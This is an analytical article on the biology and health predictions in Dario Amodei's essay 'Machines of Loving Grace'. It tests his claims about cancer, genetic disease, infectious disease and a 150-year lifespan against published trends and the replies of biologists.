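# Biology and physical health in Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

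## The argument of the October 2024 essay

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, about what the world might look like if the development of advanced AI goes well. In the first part, on biology and physical health, Amodei predicts that sufficiently powerful AI will let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The other parts cover mental health, poverty, government and work.

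Amodei came to AI from biology. According to *Dario Amodei, PhD*, a profile by the Hertz Foundation, the charity that funded his doctorate, he studied physics at Princeton, where he modelled circuits of neurons and built new devices for recording from them. He then moved to Stanford's medical school and worked on mass spectrometry, a technique for identifying molecules by their mass. He used it to study the proteins in cells and to search for cancer biomarkers, measurable signs of the disease in the body. He later worked at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also has a personal stake in the subject. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

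Amodei wrote the 2024 essay partly to correct the impression that he was a pessimist, which people had formed because he talks mostly about the dangers of AI. He had said little about the benefits because he thought market forces would deliver most of them anyway, and that an AI company praising AI sounds like a propagandist. But he thought people also needed something to hope for, and that a concrete picture would help discussion more than a heavily hedged one. He calls the predictions guesses, and aims to make them at least "educated and useful" ones. He expects many details to be wrong, and hopes that specialists will write a better version. He has done laboratory work in biology, but his company also sells the technology whose benefits he is predicting.

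### Powerful AI and the start of the clock

The whole prediction is conditional. The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" exists, a term Amodei prefers to "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction. He defines it by a list of properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, biology included. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.
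- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use: text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. So it can order materials or direct an experiment, and it does these things better than the most capable humans.
- It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and complete it alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
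- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where it must wait for the physical world or for slow software.
- The copies can pursue separate tasks or work together as human colleagues do.

Amodei summarizes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". This definition requires more than raw intelligence. A model that proved famous theorems but could not run a research project for weeks without supervision would not meet it, so the essay's timeline would not begin.

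In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he set the question of timing aside to ask what would follow. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated his definition of powerful AI and said it might be one to two years away, or considerably further. That June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it would probably arrive if the established trend of more computing power yielding more capable models held for another year or two. By his own account, then, powerful AI had not arrived by mid-2026, and the period covered by the 2024 essay's predictions had not begun.

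The 2024 essay dates its list of medical advances only once, and loosely. It says all of them might happen 7 to 12 years after the essay, or roughly 2031 to 2036, if powerful AI arrived quickly. People who repeat the claim, including Amodei, tend to omit that condition. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which gives the same window without the condition. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) drew a similar contrast between the essay and a video that Anthropic made for investors. The condition affects when the essay's prediction can be judged. If powerful AI arrives in 2035, the prediction falls due between 2040 and 2045, and slow progress before then does not count against it.

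### Returns to intelligence, and five limits on them

Amodei rejects two views of how much a "country of geniuses" would speed up progress. The first is that superior intelligence would transform the world within days. He objects that building hardware and growing cells take time. The second is that data and social friction already limit the pace of progress, so more intelligence would add very little. He takes this view seriously, crediting the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias with raising it, but finds it just as implausible.

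Amodei borrows from economics to find a position between the two. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little. He proposes treating intelligence the same way and asking what a task's returns to intelligence are, meaning how much faster the task goes when someone applies more or better thinking and changes nothing else. The answer depends on what else the task needs. He names five things that can run short or get in the way.

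The first limit is the speed of the outside world, which is probably the hardest to overcome in biology. Cultures of bacteria or other cells can take days or weeks. Animal experiments can take months, human studies often take years, and studies of long-term outcomes can take decades. Experiments also build on one another, so a large project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that greater intelligence cannot reduce.

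Amodei argues that a lack of data can also limit what intelligence achieves. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In biology, the problem is the quality of data more than the quantity. Researchers struggle to isolate one effect from the thousands of other things going on in the same cell. Amodei's example is his own protein data, which was plentiful but noisy and didn't show what type of cell a protein had come from, where in the cell it had been, or what point in its cycle the cell had reached.

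The third limit is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, small errors grow exponentially, so better measurement and more computing extend forecasts only a little. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. Amodei makes a looser claim about biology, that human metabolism is so entangled that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of any one part, and struggle more to change one part predictably. He does not say that the body is chaotic in the strict sense. He thinks this entanglement also causes some of the trouble with data.

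Human constraints include laws, habits, the behaviour of governments, and the harm some experiments would do to people. In medicine they arise late, at the clinical trial, where Amodei thinks bureaucracy adds unnecessary delay. Physical laws, the last of the five, are absolute. For example, nothing can travel faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. He leaves them off his list of the main obstacles in biology, which seems right, since a three-week wait for a cell culture is nowhere near the limits of physics.

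AI could find ways around these limits, such as a method for learning from cells in a dish what now requires a live animal, an instrument that collects the missing data, or a better-run trial system. Amodei therefore expects the limits to hold AI back heavily at first and less over time. He thinks powerful AI will probably help to build still more powerful AI, but that this will matter less to science than people imagine, because the extra intelligence would still be limited by slow cells and poor data.

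### From a virtual biologist to a tenfold rate

Amodei concedes that the mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists who moved into biology over the past 30 years did well but did not transform the field as promised. He also concedes that many biologists still expect little from AI, despite AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes and won its creators a share of a Nobel Prize. Their usual objection is that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more of it or improve it.

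Amodei replies that the objection about limits on data and speed mistakes powerful AI for a tool for data analysis, which he calls the most common misunderstanding he meets on this subject. Powerful AI as he defines it would be a virtual biologist. It would choose experiments, run them through laboratory robots or by telling people what to do (as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students), look at the results, and invent new ways of measuring when the old ones fell short. It could therefore run experiments to get the data it lacked. The rest of the argument depends on this distinction, because an AI that only analysed data would leave the limits on data and speed unchanged.

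He next writes that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques that let researchers measure living things broadly or intervene in them precisely. His examples include CRISPR, a method of editing genes; genome sequencing; better microscopes; optogenetics, which makes a neuron fire when light shines on it; mRNA vaccines; and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a cancer. A few are ideas, such as the germ theory of disease. He argues that these discoveries matter so much because they overcome the complexity and bad data that slow other research.

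Amodei thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times faster with many more talented and creative researchers, and he gives three reasons. First, a very small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that discovery depends on skill rather than random search, where long experiments might well be the limiting factor. Second, the discoveries tend to come years after they became possible. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. Third, successful projects often began as small efforts or afterthoughts that few people thought promising, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than money.

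He adds that many, perhaps most, of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. He infers from all this that scientists clever enough to connect what biologists already know could make hundreds of them. He cites AlphaFold as proof of principle, though he grants that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

This evidence is only suggestive. Amodei gives no source for the figures of one discovery a year and half of all progress, and he hedges both. The three observations all come from looking back at successes. The step from bacterial immunity to gene editing is easier to spot in hindsight than it would have been in 1990. Even a smarter reader of the literature would have found many other promising connections that led nowhere, and would have needed experiments to tell them apart. A list of small projects that succeeded also doesn't show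 how many failed. That the same few people make discovery after discovery probably reflects both their skill and the money and students that a laboratory attracts after its first success.

The arithmetic also has a gap. Suppose the major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half of biology continues at its old pace. Progress then runs at 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 times the old rate. Ten years would yield 55 years' worth, just inside the predicted range, and five years would yield about 27, well short of it. To get the full factor of ten, the routine half has to speed up too. Amodei answers that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the major discoveries, and a virtual biologist would do routine work as well. But slow cells and slow animals are hardest to avoid in routine work.

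### Why a century in ten years, and not in one

Progress at ten times the present rate for 5 to 10 years gives the essay's headline figure of 50 to 100 years. Amodei is also open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in a single year. This looks odd, because 1,000 years of progress in 10 years and 100 in one are the same average rate, a hundred times the present one.

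The reason is latency, the time an experiment must take no matter how intelligent the people or machines running it are. If each experiment takes time *L*, and a project needs *n* of them in sequence because each depends on the result of the one before, the project takes at least *n* × *L*. Running more projects in parallel increases total output but doesn't reduce that minimum.

A field that runs ten projects at a time, each made up of five one-year experiments in sequence, has ten results after five years. If it ran a hundred at a time, it would have a hundred results after five years, but it would still have none after the first year, however many projects it ran. Parallel work can therefore make a decade much more productive, but it can't produce results in a year when no project has time to finish.

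The same logic applies between discoveries. Amodei describes serial dependence, where someone must make discovery A before anyone has the tools or knowledge for discovery B. If each discovery takes five years, a decade allows a chain of two. If a century of biology consisted of long chains, say twenty discoveries each depending on the last, each chain would take a hundred years however many researchers joined in. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that most major discoveries are independent, which Amodei supports mainly with his general experience as a biologist. AI could also speed up a chain by choosing experiments better. A project that needed three experiments instead of five would take three years, and a decade would then allow a chain of three.

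Parallel work also requires more physical resources. Ten times as many projects need roughly ten times as many benches, mice and technicians, and running more copies of a program doesn't directly supply any of them. Amodei can answer this with his third observation, that great discoveries take little money.

### Trials, patients and the compressed century

New treatments have to pass through clinical trials, and Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on the drugs. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, and it takes a very large study to show so small a benefit reliably. As a rule of thumb, halving the size of the effect quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. Drugs that work very well go faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. He concludes that a very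 effective drug could take about a year from start to finish. In 2026 he said that getting through the regulators typically takes seven to eight years. With many drugs in trials at once and only a few attempts needed for each, delays of about a year would fit within his 5 to 10 years. Better animal and cell models might cut the number of attempts further, which would matter most for drugs against ageing, because ageing takes decades. He also argues that people generally do get to use a medicine once it exists, whereas technologies such as nuclear power work but meet social resistance.

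Amodei calls his forecast the "compressed 21st century", meaning that within a few years of developing powerful AI, humanity would make all the progress in biology and medicine that humans alone would have made this century. He thinks the phrase makes the forecast easier to grasp, since readers can consider what medicine achieved in the 20th century, or ask what ten more inventions like CRISPR and fifty like CAR-T would bring. His own list of advances ranges from controlling nearly all infectious disease to doubling the human lifespan, and he says he used no rigorous method to draw it up.

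## The essay's predictions for disease and lifespan, checked against the record

None of the predictions on Amodei's list has reached its deadline yet. But he supports several of them with past trends, arguing that another century of the same progress would roughly achieve what he predicts. Anyone can already check those trends and calculate where another century of them would lead.

### Infectious disease and mRNA vaccines

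Amodei expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease. He doesn't regard this as radical, since the 20th century brought such large advances against these diseases. He thinks mRNA vaccines already point towards "vaccines for anything". These vaccines give the body's cells instructions for making a piece of a germ, so that the immune system learns to recognize it. He cautions that bacteria that evolve resistance to many drugs inside hospitals may remain a problem, and that whether a disease disappears everywhere or only in some places may depend on poverty.

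The exception for resistant bacteria is large. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators, 2024) estimated that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and forecast that the toll would rise to 1.91 million a year by 2050. Not all of those infections start in hospitals.

The US government has meanwhile cut support for mRNA vaccines, the technology Amodei was counting on. On August 5, 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA, its agency for preparing against pandemics and other emergencies. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million, and the department said it would start no new ones. It let a few final-stage contracts finish and left other uses of mRNA alone. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the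 vaccines fail to protect effectively against infections such as COVID and flu. He was at best half right, because protection against catching COVID fades within months but protection against severe illness lasts longer. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, called the decision "just wrong", as AJMC (2025) reported.

Earlier that year the department had also cancelled Moderna's contract for a bird flu vaccine, worth about $766 million according to BioSpace's *Moderna Loses $760M+ Government Bird Flu Contract as Vaccine Uncertainties Mount* (2025). In December an international coalition that funds epidemic vaccines offered up to $54.3 million for the vaccine's late-stage trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Moderna Gets Bird Flu Shot Funding After HHS Ends Contract* (2025). So other funders can replace some of the lost money, though in this case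 only a small part.

The BARDA cuts count against Amodei's unstated assumption that governments would keep paying for a technology that works. They don't strictly refute his claim that medicines generally reach patients once they exist, because the cuts affected vaccines that were still in development.

Deployment is under strain too, at least for vaccines. In 2025 EMARKETER reported that US health officials were dropping their COVID vaccine recommendations for children and pregnant women, and that several states were considering bills to ban or limit mRNA vaccines. In a Davos panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *Technology in the World / Davos 2025* (2025), Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, estimated that the backlash against its COVID vaccine involved perhaps 10 to 20% of people. If that many people refused a cancer drug, everyone else would still get its full benefit, but a contagious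 disease like measles keeps spreading unless about 95% of people are immune. Amodei's claim about deployment is therefore weakest for vaccines, which his prediction about infectious disease depends on most. Better treatments would help people who skipped the vaccine, but they wouldn't stop the spread in the same way.

### Cancer

Amodei thinks cuts of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cases "seem possible". He also says cancer is probably the hardest of these diseases to eliminate completely, and he wouldn't be surprised if some rare and difficult types persisted. His argument starts from the cancer death rate, which he says has fallen by about 2% a year for the last few decades. At that pace, he reasons, human science would eliminate most cancer this century without AI.

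A rate that falls by 2% a year stands at 0.98ⁿ of its starting value after *n* years, so it falls by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. "Most cancer" is a fair description of 87%, at least for deaths. But at the same rate, reaching the essay's 95% figure would take 148 years, about half a century longer.

The 2% figure is also too high. According to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026*, the age-adjusted US cancer death rate fell by an average of 1.5% a year from 2014 to 2023. From its peak in 1991 to 2023, it fell by 34%, or about 1.3% a year.

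| Yearly fall in death rate | After 50 years | After 100 years | Time to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (Amodei's figure) | 64% | 87% | 148 years |
| 1.5% (2014–2023) | 53% | 78% | 198 years |
| 1.3% (1991–2023) | 48% | 73% | about 230 years |

The society expects about 626,000 Americans to die of cancer in 2026. Applied to that number, a century of 1.5% annual declines would leave about 138,000 deaths a year, while a 95% cut would leave 31,000. To reach 95% in a century, the death rate would have to fall by 3% a year, twice as fast as it has recently. That isn't absurd, but it would require AI to do more than compress a century of progress at the recent pace.

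Amodei could answer that cures arrive in jumps. He points out that CAR-T therapy has already largely cured some types of leukaemia, and a smooth national average is a poor guide to when the next such therapy will come. This answer is reasonable, but it means he can no longer use the trend as evidence, and his prediction then depends on whether AI can find the therapies.

Some of the past decline also came from changes other than laboratory research. The society credits reductions in smoking along with better treatment and earlier detection. People who have already quit can't add to the decline by quitting again, and a virtual biologist would not make the remaining smokers quit. Cigarettes still account for 19% of US cases, and all the avoidable causes together account for at least 40%. If those estimates are about right, removing every known avoidable cause would still leave more than half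 of all cases.

The record gives even less support to the prediction about new cases, since many common cancers are becoming more frequent. Breast cancer in women rose by 1% a year from 2013 to 2022, and by 1.4% a year in those under 50. AARP's *More Americans Are Surviving Cancer* lists prostate, liver and pancreatic cancer among the others on the rise. Colorectal cancer is falling by 0.9% a year overall but rising by 2.9% a year in people under 50, according to the Cancer Research Institute's *Cancer in 2026*. Screening accounts for some of the increases, because it finds tumours that doctors would once have missed, but the figures still show no overall downward trend for AI to accelerate.

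A 95% cut in new cancer cases would need new kinds of prevention, and Amodei is hopeful about very selective drugs that stop a cancer at its earliest stage. Vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, is one good precedent. Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Invasive cervical cancer incidence following bivalent human papillomavirus vaccination*, found no cases among Scottish women who had received the vaccine at 12 or 13. But most cancers, unlike cervical cancer, don't have a single main cause that a vaccine can block.

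### Genetic disease

Amodei predicts that better embryo screening will probably prevent most genetic disease, and that a safer, more reliable successor to CRISPR may cure most of it in people already alive. He expects diseases that affect a large fraction of the body's cells to persist longest.

The best evidence for the second prediction came seven months after the essay. KJ Muldoon, a boy born in Philadelphia in August 2024, had a severe deficiency of CPS1, an enzyme that the liver needs to clear ammonia from the blood. About half of babies with the disease die in early infancy. *Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease* (Musunuru and colleagues, 2025) describes a treatment designed for his particular mutation. It used a base editor, a descendant of CRISPR that changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Fatty particles, like those used in mRNA vaccines,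 carried the instructions for the editor to his liver.

The team had the treatment ready in about six months, and regulators cleared it in about a week. KJ received his first infusion at around seven months old and a second a month later. In the seven weeks after the first infusion, he could eat more protein and needed half as much of the medicine that removes nitrogen from his blood. He had no serious side effects.

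The treatment improved his condition but was not yet a proven cure. The researchers didn't biopsy his liver because of the risk, so they couldn't measure how many cells they had corrected. They also asked for longer follow-up. The liver is the easiest organ to reach this way because it takes up fatty particles from the blood. Brain and muscle are much harder to reach, which fits Amodei's caveat about diseases of the whole body. Still, a human team went from diagnosis to treatment in six months, which is remarkably fast.

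Embryo screening already works for many diseases caused by a single gene. Clinics have offered it since around 1990 to couples who conceive by IVF, testing a few cells from each embryo before choosing one to implant. But couples need to know which disease to test for, and many learn that they carry a harmful gene only when they have an affected child. IVF also accounts for less than 3% of US births. Preventing most genetic disease this way would require many more people to conceive by IVF, however good the test became.

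Screening is less reliable for diseases that depend on thousands of genes. Companies add up the small genetic effects into a score and rank the embryos by it. Lencz and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, used a model to estimate that choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos could cut the risk of schizophrenia by about half. For most couples, that is a drop from roughly 1% to 0.5%. Ruling out only embryos with very high scores reduced the risk much less. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics judged in 2024 that such screening was not yet appropriate for clinical use.

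### Alzheimer's, heart disease and biological freedom

Amodei thinks there is a good chance that relatively simple measures will eventually prevent Alzheimer's, once better tools show what causes it. He adds that existing damage may be very hard to reverse. Current drugs are far from preventing the disease. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck and colleagues, 2023) reports that lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid protein from the brain, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months.

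For heart disease, diabetes, obesity and autoimmune disease he predicts only "improved treatment", the safest prediction on his list. Deaths from heart disease had already fallen by more than half, and the GLP-1 drugs had made great progress against obesity and diabetes. He also predicts "biological freedom", by which he means people having full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction. The GLP-1 drugs are a step towards it, but people who stop taking them usually regain much of the weight. He sets no measure for biological freedom, so it would be hard to tell when the prediction had come true.

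### A lifespan of 150 years

The essay's boldest prediction is a doubling of the human lifespan to 150. Amodei calls this "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century. On a Davos panel on January 23, 2025, he said that doubling the lifespan through a century of human work was "not at all crazy", and that with AI "we may be able to get" there in 5 to 10 years.

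A stronger version of the claim soon spread. Windows Central's *OpenAI safety researcher announces their departure over safety concerns* (2025) reproduced a post on X whose caption attributed to Amodei an even-odds bet on a lifespan of 150 by 2037. The article's quotations come from the panel, where his answer mentioned neither odds nor 2037. A page of notes titled *I would bet even odds that by 2037, human lifespan will have...* links the caption to a different event, an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*. Zurich Insurance's *Dario Amodei in conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes* (2025) confirms that the two discussed living to 150. The notes paraphrase Amodei as considering it possible that people will live to 140 or 150 by 2037 if advanced AI arrives by 2027. That is a much weaker claim than even odds, a phrase that may be Amodei's or only the poster's.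 The 2037 date applies his usual ten-year interval after powerful AI to an assumed arrival in 2027.

The trend is a poor guide because most of the 20th century's gain came from preventing early deaths, and a society can make that gain only once. If 30 of every 100 babies die in infancy and the other 70 live to 60 on average, life expectancy at birth is 42. If doctors save all 30 babies, and they too live to 60 on average, life expectancy rises to 60, although adults live no longer than before.

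The later record fits this explanation. US life expectancy rose from about 39 to 49 between 1880 and 1900, but only from 74 to 76 between 1980 and 2000, after medicine had turned from infections to chronic disease. These figures appear in Freethink's *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*, and Kurzweil is even more optimistic than Amodei. At the later pace, life expectancy would rise by ten years per century, so adding 75 years would take 750 years. Compressing the next hundred years of medicine into ten would then bring life expectancy into the eighties.

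In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), published in the same month as Amodei's essay, Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues studied deaths from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived people. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall since 1990. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men in these populations were likely to reach 100, unless medicine could markedly slow ageing itself. They defined radical life extension as a gain of three years of life expectancy per decade. Even at that pace, which they called implausible, adding 75 years to life expectancy would take 250 years.

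The paper undermines Amodei's extrapolation, but it doesn't show that slowing ageing is impossible. Olshansky told Gizmodo that the field had "a lot of good science going on" but also exaggeration, and that he wished people would stop promising lives of 120 or 150 years. One critic on the LessWrong page for *The Personal Implications of AGI Realism* objected that Amodei extrapolates from life expectancy even though progress in maximum lifespan has been "exactly zero". Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, still has the longest confirmed lifespan.

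An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles about every 8 years, so someone 75 years older has about 660 times the risk (2^(75/8)). To give people of 150 the same risk that people of 75 have now, with the same 75-year shift at other adult ages, medicine would have to cut the risk of death about 660-fold at every adult age.

Amodei could be right about every disease he lists and still be wrong that lifespan will double, because curing diseases one by one adds too few years. Cancer causes about a fifth of US deaths, but removing a fifth of the risk of death at every age would add only about 2.6 years to life expectancy, because the remaining risk keeps doubling with age. Removing nine-tenths of the risk at every age would add about 27 years, which would still leave life expectancy near 100.

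The alternative is to slow ageing. If the risk doubled every 16 years instead of every 8, starting from birth, a 150-year-old would have the same risk as a 75-year-old today. People who are already adults would need a stronger treatment. Someone who began treatment at 40 would have to age at about a third of the normal speed, so that they aged only 35 years over the next 110.

As evidence that ageing can be slowed, Amodei writes that existing drugs increase maximum lifespan in rats by 25 to 50% with limited ill effects. Recent results in mice support the lower part of that range. *The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan and lifespan* (Gkioni et al., 2025) reports that trametinib, a cancer drug, and rapamycin, which transplant patients take, together lengthened median and maximum lifespan by roughly 30%. If the same percentage carried over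 to people, which nobody has shown, a life expectancy of 75 would become about 98. Laboratory mice often die of tumours, and both drugs slow tumour growth, so some of the gain may come from delaying cancer.

Amodei also points to animals such as turtles, some of which live 200 years, as proof that humans are not at a theoretical limit on lifespan. The bowhead whale would be a better example, since it is a mammal and can also live about 200 years. But these animals show only that long-lived bodies can evolve over millions of years, whereas a drug would have to change a human body that already exists.

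Amodei concedes that slowing ageing is a different problem from preventing childhood deaths, but argues that smooth trends in complicated things always combine many different parts. He thinks human science would probably have found some way to continue the rise in lifespan. That argument might be persuasive if the trend had stayed smooth, but the rise had already slowed sharply before he wrote.

Amodei admits in a footnote that nobody may know within the 5 to 10 years whether lifespan has doubled. How long it would take to find out depends on the treatment. Of 10,000 Americans aged 80, about 500 die in a normal year. If a drug cut that risk 660-fold, fewer than one would die, and the effect would be obvious within months. A drug that slowed ageing from youth onwards would barely change the death figures for decades, because so few young people die. For that reason, Amodei guesses that the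 most important missing tool is a reliable biomarker of ageing. The biomarker would have to keep tracking ageing after researchers started designing drugs to improve their patients' scores on it, since a drug could easily change a protein in the blood without lengthening anyone's life.

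## Whether AI can do a biologist's work: replies and results since late 2024

Most of the advances on Amodei's list, including a biomarker of ageing, would have to begin with laboratory experiments. Biologists who replied to the essay generally agreed that AI would help with those experiments, but they disagreed with him about how much of the work is thinking.

### Slow cells and poor measurements

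Niko McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024) came out within a month of the essay. McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, which publishes essays on biology, argues that many of the obstacles to biological progress are "biophysical, rather than computational". One example is cloning DNA, which almost every project in molecular biology requires. Researchers copy a piece of DNA, paste it into a loop of DNA and put the loop into living cells. Each step takes several hours to a day, and the whole process can take a week. Human cells also divide only about once a day, so growing a thousand cells from one edited cell takes about ten days, no matter how well someone planned the edit.

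Experiments are expensive too. Making one letter of DNA cost about $20 in 2000 and costs about 10 cents now, but the price has stayed flat or risen since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs a gene of 3,000 letters, or about $300 worth of DNA. An AI testing 10,000 such proteins would need about $3 million worth of DNA before anyone ran an experiment.

McCarty also complains that biologists can't measure enough of what happens inside a cell. The bacterium *E. coli* has about 4,400 genes that code for proteins, and the functions of hundreds of them are unknown. Nobody can reliably predict whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene. When researchers deleted the gene *Akt1* in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest appeared normal, probably because related proteins compensated. Most methods capture a cell at only one moment, which makes it hard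 to learn how one change leads to another.

Robots could run experiments around the clock, but McCarty doubts that they will take over soon, because even common experiments often fail to replicate and someone has to find out why. He quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, which builds AI scientists. Rodriques's laboratory in London spent six months working out why one project kept failing. A chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket in a cell culture well and interfering with an enzyme. To catch that, a robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that nobody had told it to look for. The example is evidence more about what robots can perceive than about how well AI can reason, since an AI that saw the film might have suspected the gasket sooner than the humans did.

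McCarty proposes several remedies. Biologists could replace *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or find ways to clone DNA without living cells. They could also try to cut the price of DNA another hundredfold. Some of these changes would help only modestly. Faster bacteria, for example, would take a day or two off the week of cloning, making it at most 1.4 times as fast. The most ambitious remedy is a virtual cell, a computer model accurate enough to replace many experiments on real cells. But building one first requires far better measurements of real cells, and the model can't replace the experiments that provide them.

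McCarty and Amodei agree on more than this suggests. McCarty points out that Amodei also lists slow experiments and biological complexity as obstacles, and thinks AI would probably help overcome both. They differ over what should come first. Amodei expects powerful AI to invent the missing tools, while McCarty wants people to start building them now, partly because the resulting data would help train more capable AI. If a virtual biologist could invent better instruments, it would answer McCarty's complaint about measurement, but it would have more trouble speeding up experiments on cells that divide once a day.

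### What AlphaFold had and cancer research lacks

Amodei cites AlphaFold as proof of principle, but its makers had unusually good data. As Transformer, a publication about AI policy, explained in August 2026, they could train it on the Protein Data Bank, a huge collection of protein structures in a standard format. They also knew they wanted it to produce a three-dimensional shape, and structural biologists already had ways of checking a predicted shape against a real protein.

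Cancer researchers have no equivalent collection, and cancer is more than 200 diseases. The right treatment for one might be a small molecule, and for another a living cell. A biopsy shows a few of a tumour's cells at one moment, but the tumour contains many different mutations and keeps changing. Old records may not help much either. Transformer quotes the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who says that his field has "piles and piles of data" but doesn't know how to clean it up, or even whether it can.

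A virtual biologist could get around Lowe's problem by running new experiments and recording them properly, as some biotechnology companies already do. An objection from Martin Borch Jensen, the founder of Gordian Biotechnology, is harder to answer. He told Transformer that AI will get stuck on questions whose data nobody can produce in bulk. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, gave the lifespan of a primate as an example. A laboratory could buy a thousand monkeys instead of ten, at enormous cost, but would still have to wait decades for them to die. Amodei concedes this kind of delay in principle, so the disagreement is about how many important questions involve it. Studies of ageing often do, unlike studies of how a protein binds to a drug.

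Transformer's claim that measuring what is in a cell kills it is too strong, however. McCarty describes Live-seq, a method that draws a tiny sample of fluid from a cell and reads the RNA in it without killing the cell. Abhishaike Mahajan, who works on AI for cancer drugs at Noetik, gives another example in *AI After Drug Development*, an interview with *Asterisk* magazine. Recursion Pharmaceuticals used to stain its cells with dyes, which usually meant killing them. It stopped when it found that its AI models did just as well with images of unstained cells, and it can now watch the same living cells for weeks. In this case, better AI eased a limit on data, as Amodei predicted.

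Kimmel also doubts that robots can replace people at the bench, because nobody can build anything like a human hand. Factory robots repeat the same motions, while a biologist constantly adjusts to faint signals. Transformer adds that machines able to handle wriggling mouse pups may be years or decades away. Until then, Amodei's virtual biologist would have to have human technicians do such work.

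### Whether CRISPR came late

Amodei's best example of a late discovery is CRISPR, which biologists took about 25 years to turn into a gene editor. The history suggests that they spent much of that time waiting for data, not for an idea that more intelligence could have supplied.

Japanese researchers noticed the odd repeats in *E. coli* in 1987. Some of the short stretches of DNA between the repeats match the DNA of viruses, which was the clue to the repeats' purpose. Nobody could see a match until other people had sequenced the viruses, and nobody sequenced a bacterium's complete genome until 1995. According to Eric Lander's history *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016), the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica made the connection in 2003. He and his colleagues compared about 4,500 of these stretches with the public databases and found matches for 88, or 2%. In 1990 they would probably have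 found almost none. Several journals turned the work down, and it didn't appear until 2005, when two other groups published the same observation. The three groups' similar timing suggests that the discovery came soon after the data allowed it.

Experiments took up most of the remaining years. In 2007 researchers at the food company Danisco showed that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses. In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that it attacks DNA, and pointed out that a way to destroy chosen DNA sequences could be useful outside bacteria. So the idea of using CRISPR as a tool came four years before a working version. Researchers still lacked a complete list of its parts. Emmanuelle Charpentier's group found an essential piece of RNA in 2011, and in 2012 Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna showed how to aim the cutting enzyme at a chosen sequence.

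Someone cleverer searching the databases might have found the viral matches a few years before Mojica. Few laboratories were working on the CRISPR repeats, so a larger field might also have done the later experiments faster. At a rough guess, this could have saved five or ten of the 25 years, which would be a large gain. But much of the delay came from missing data and from experiments that depended on one another, both of which Amodei lists among the factors that limit what intelligence can achieve.

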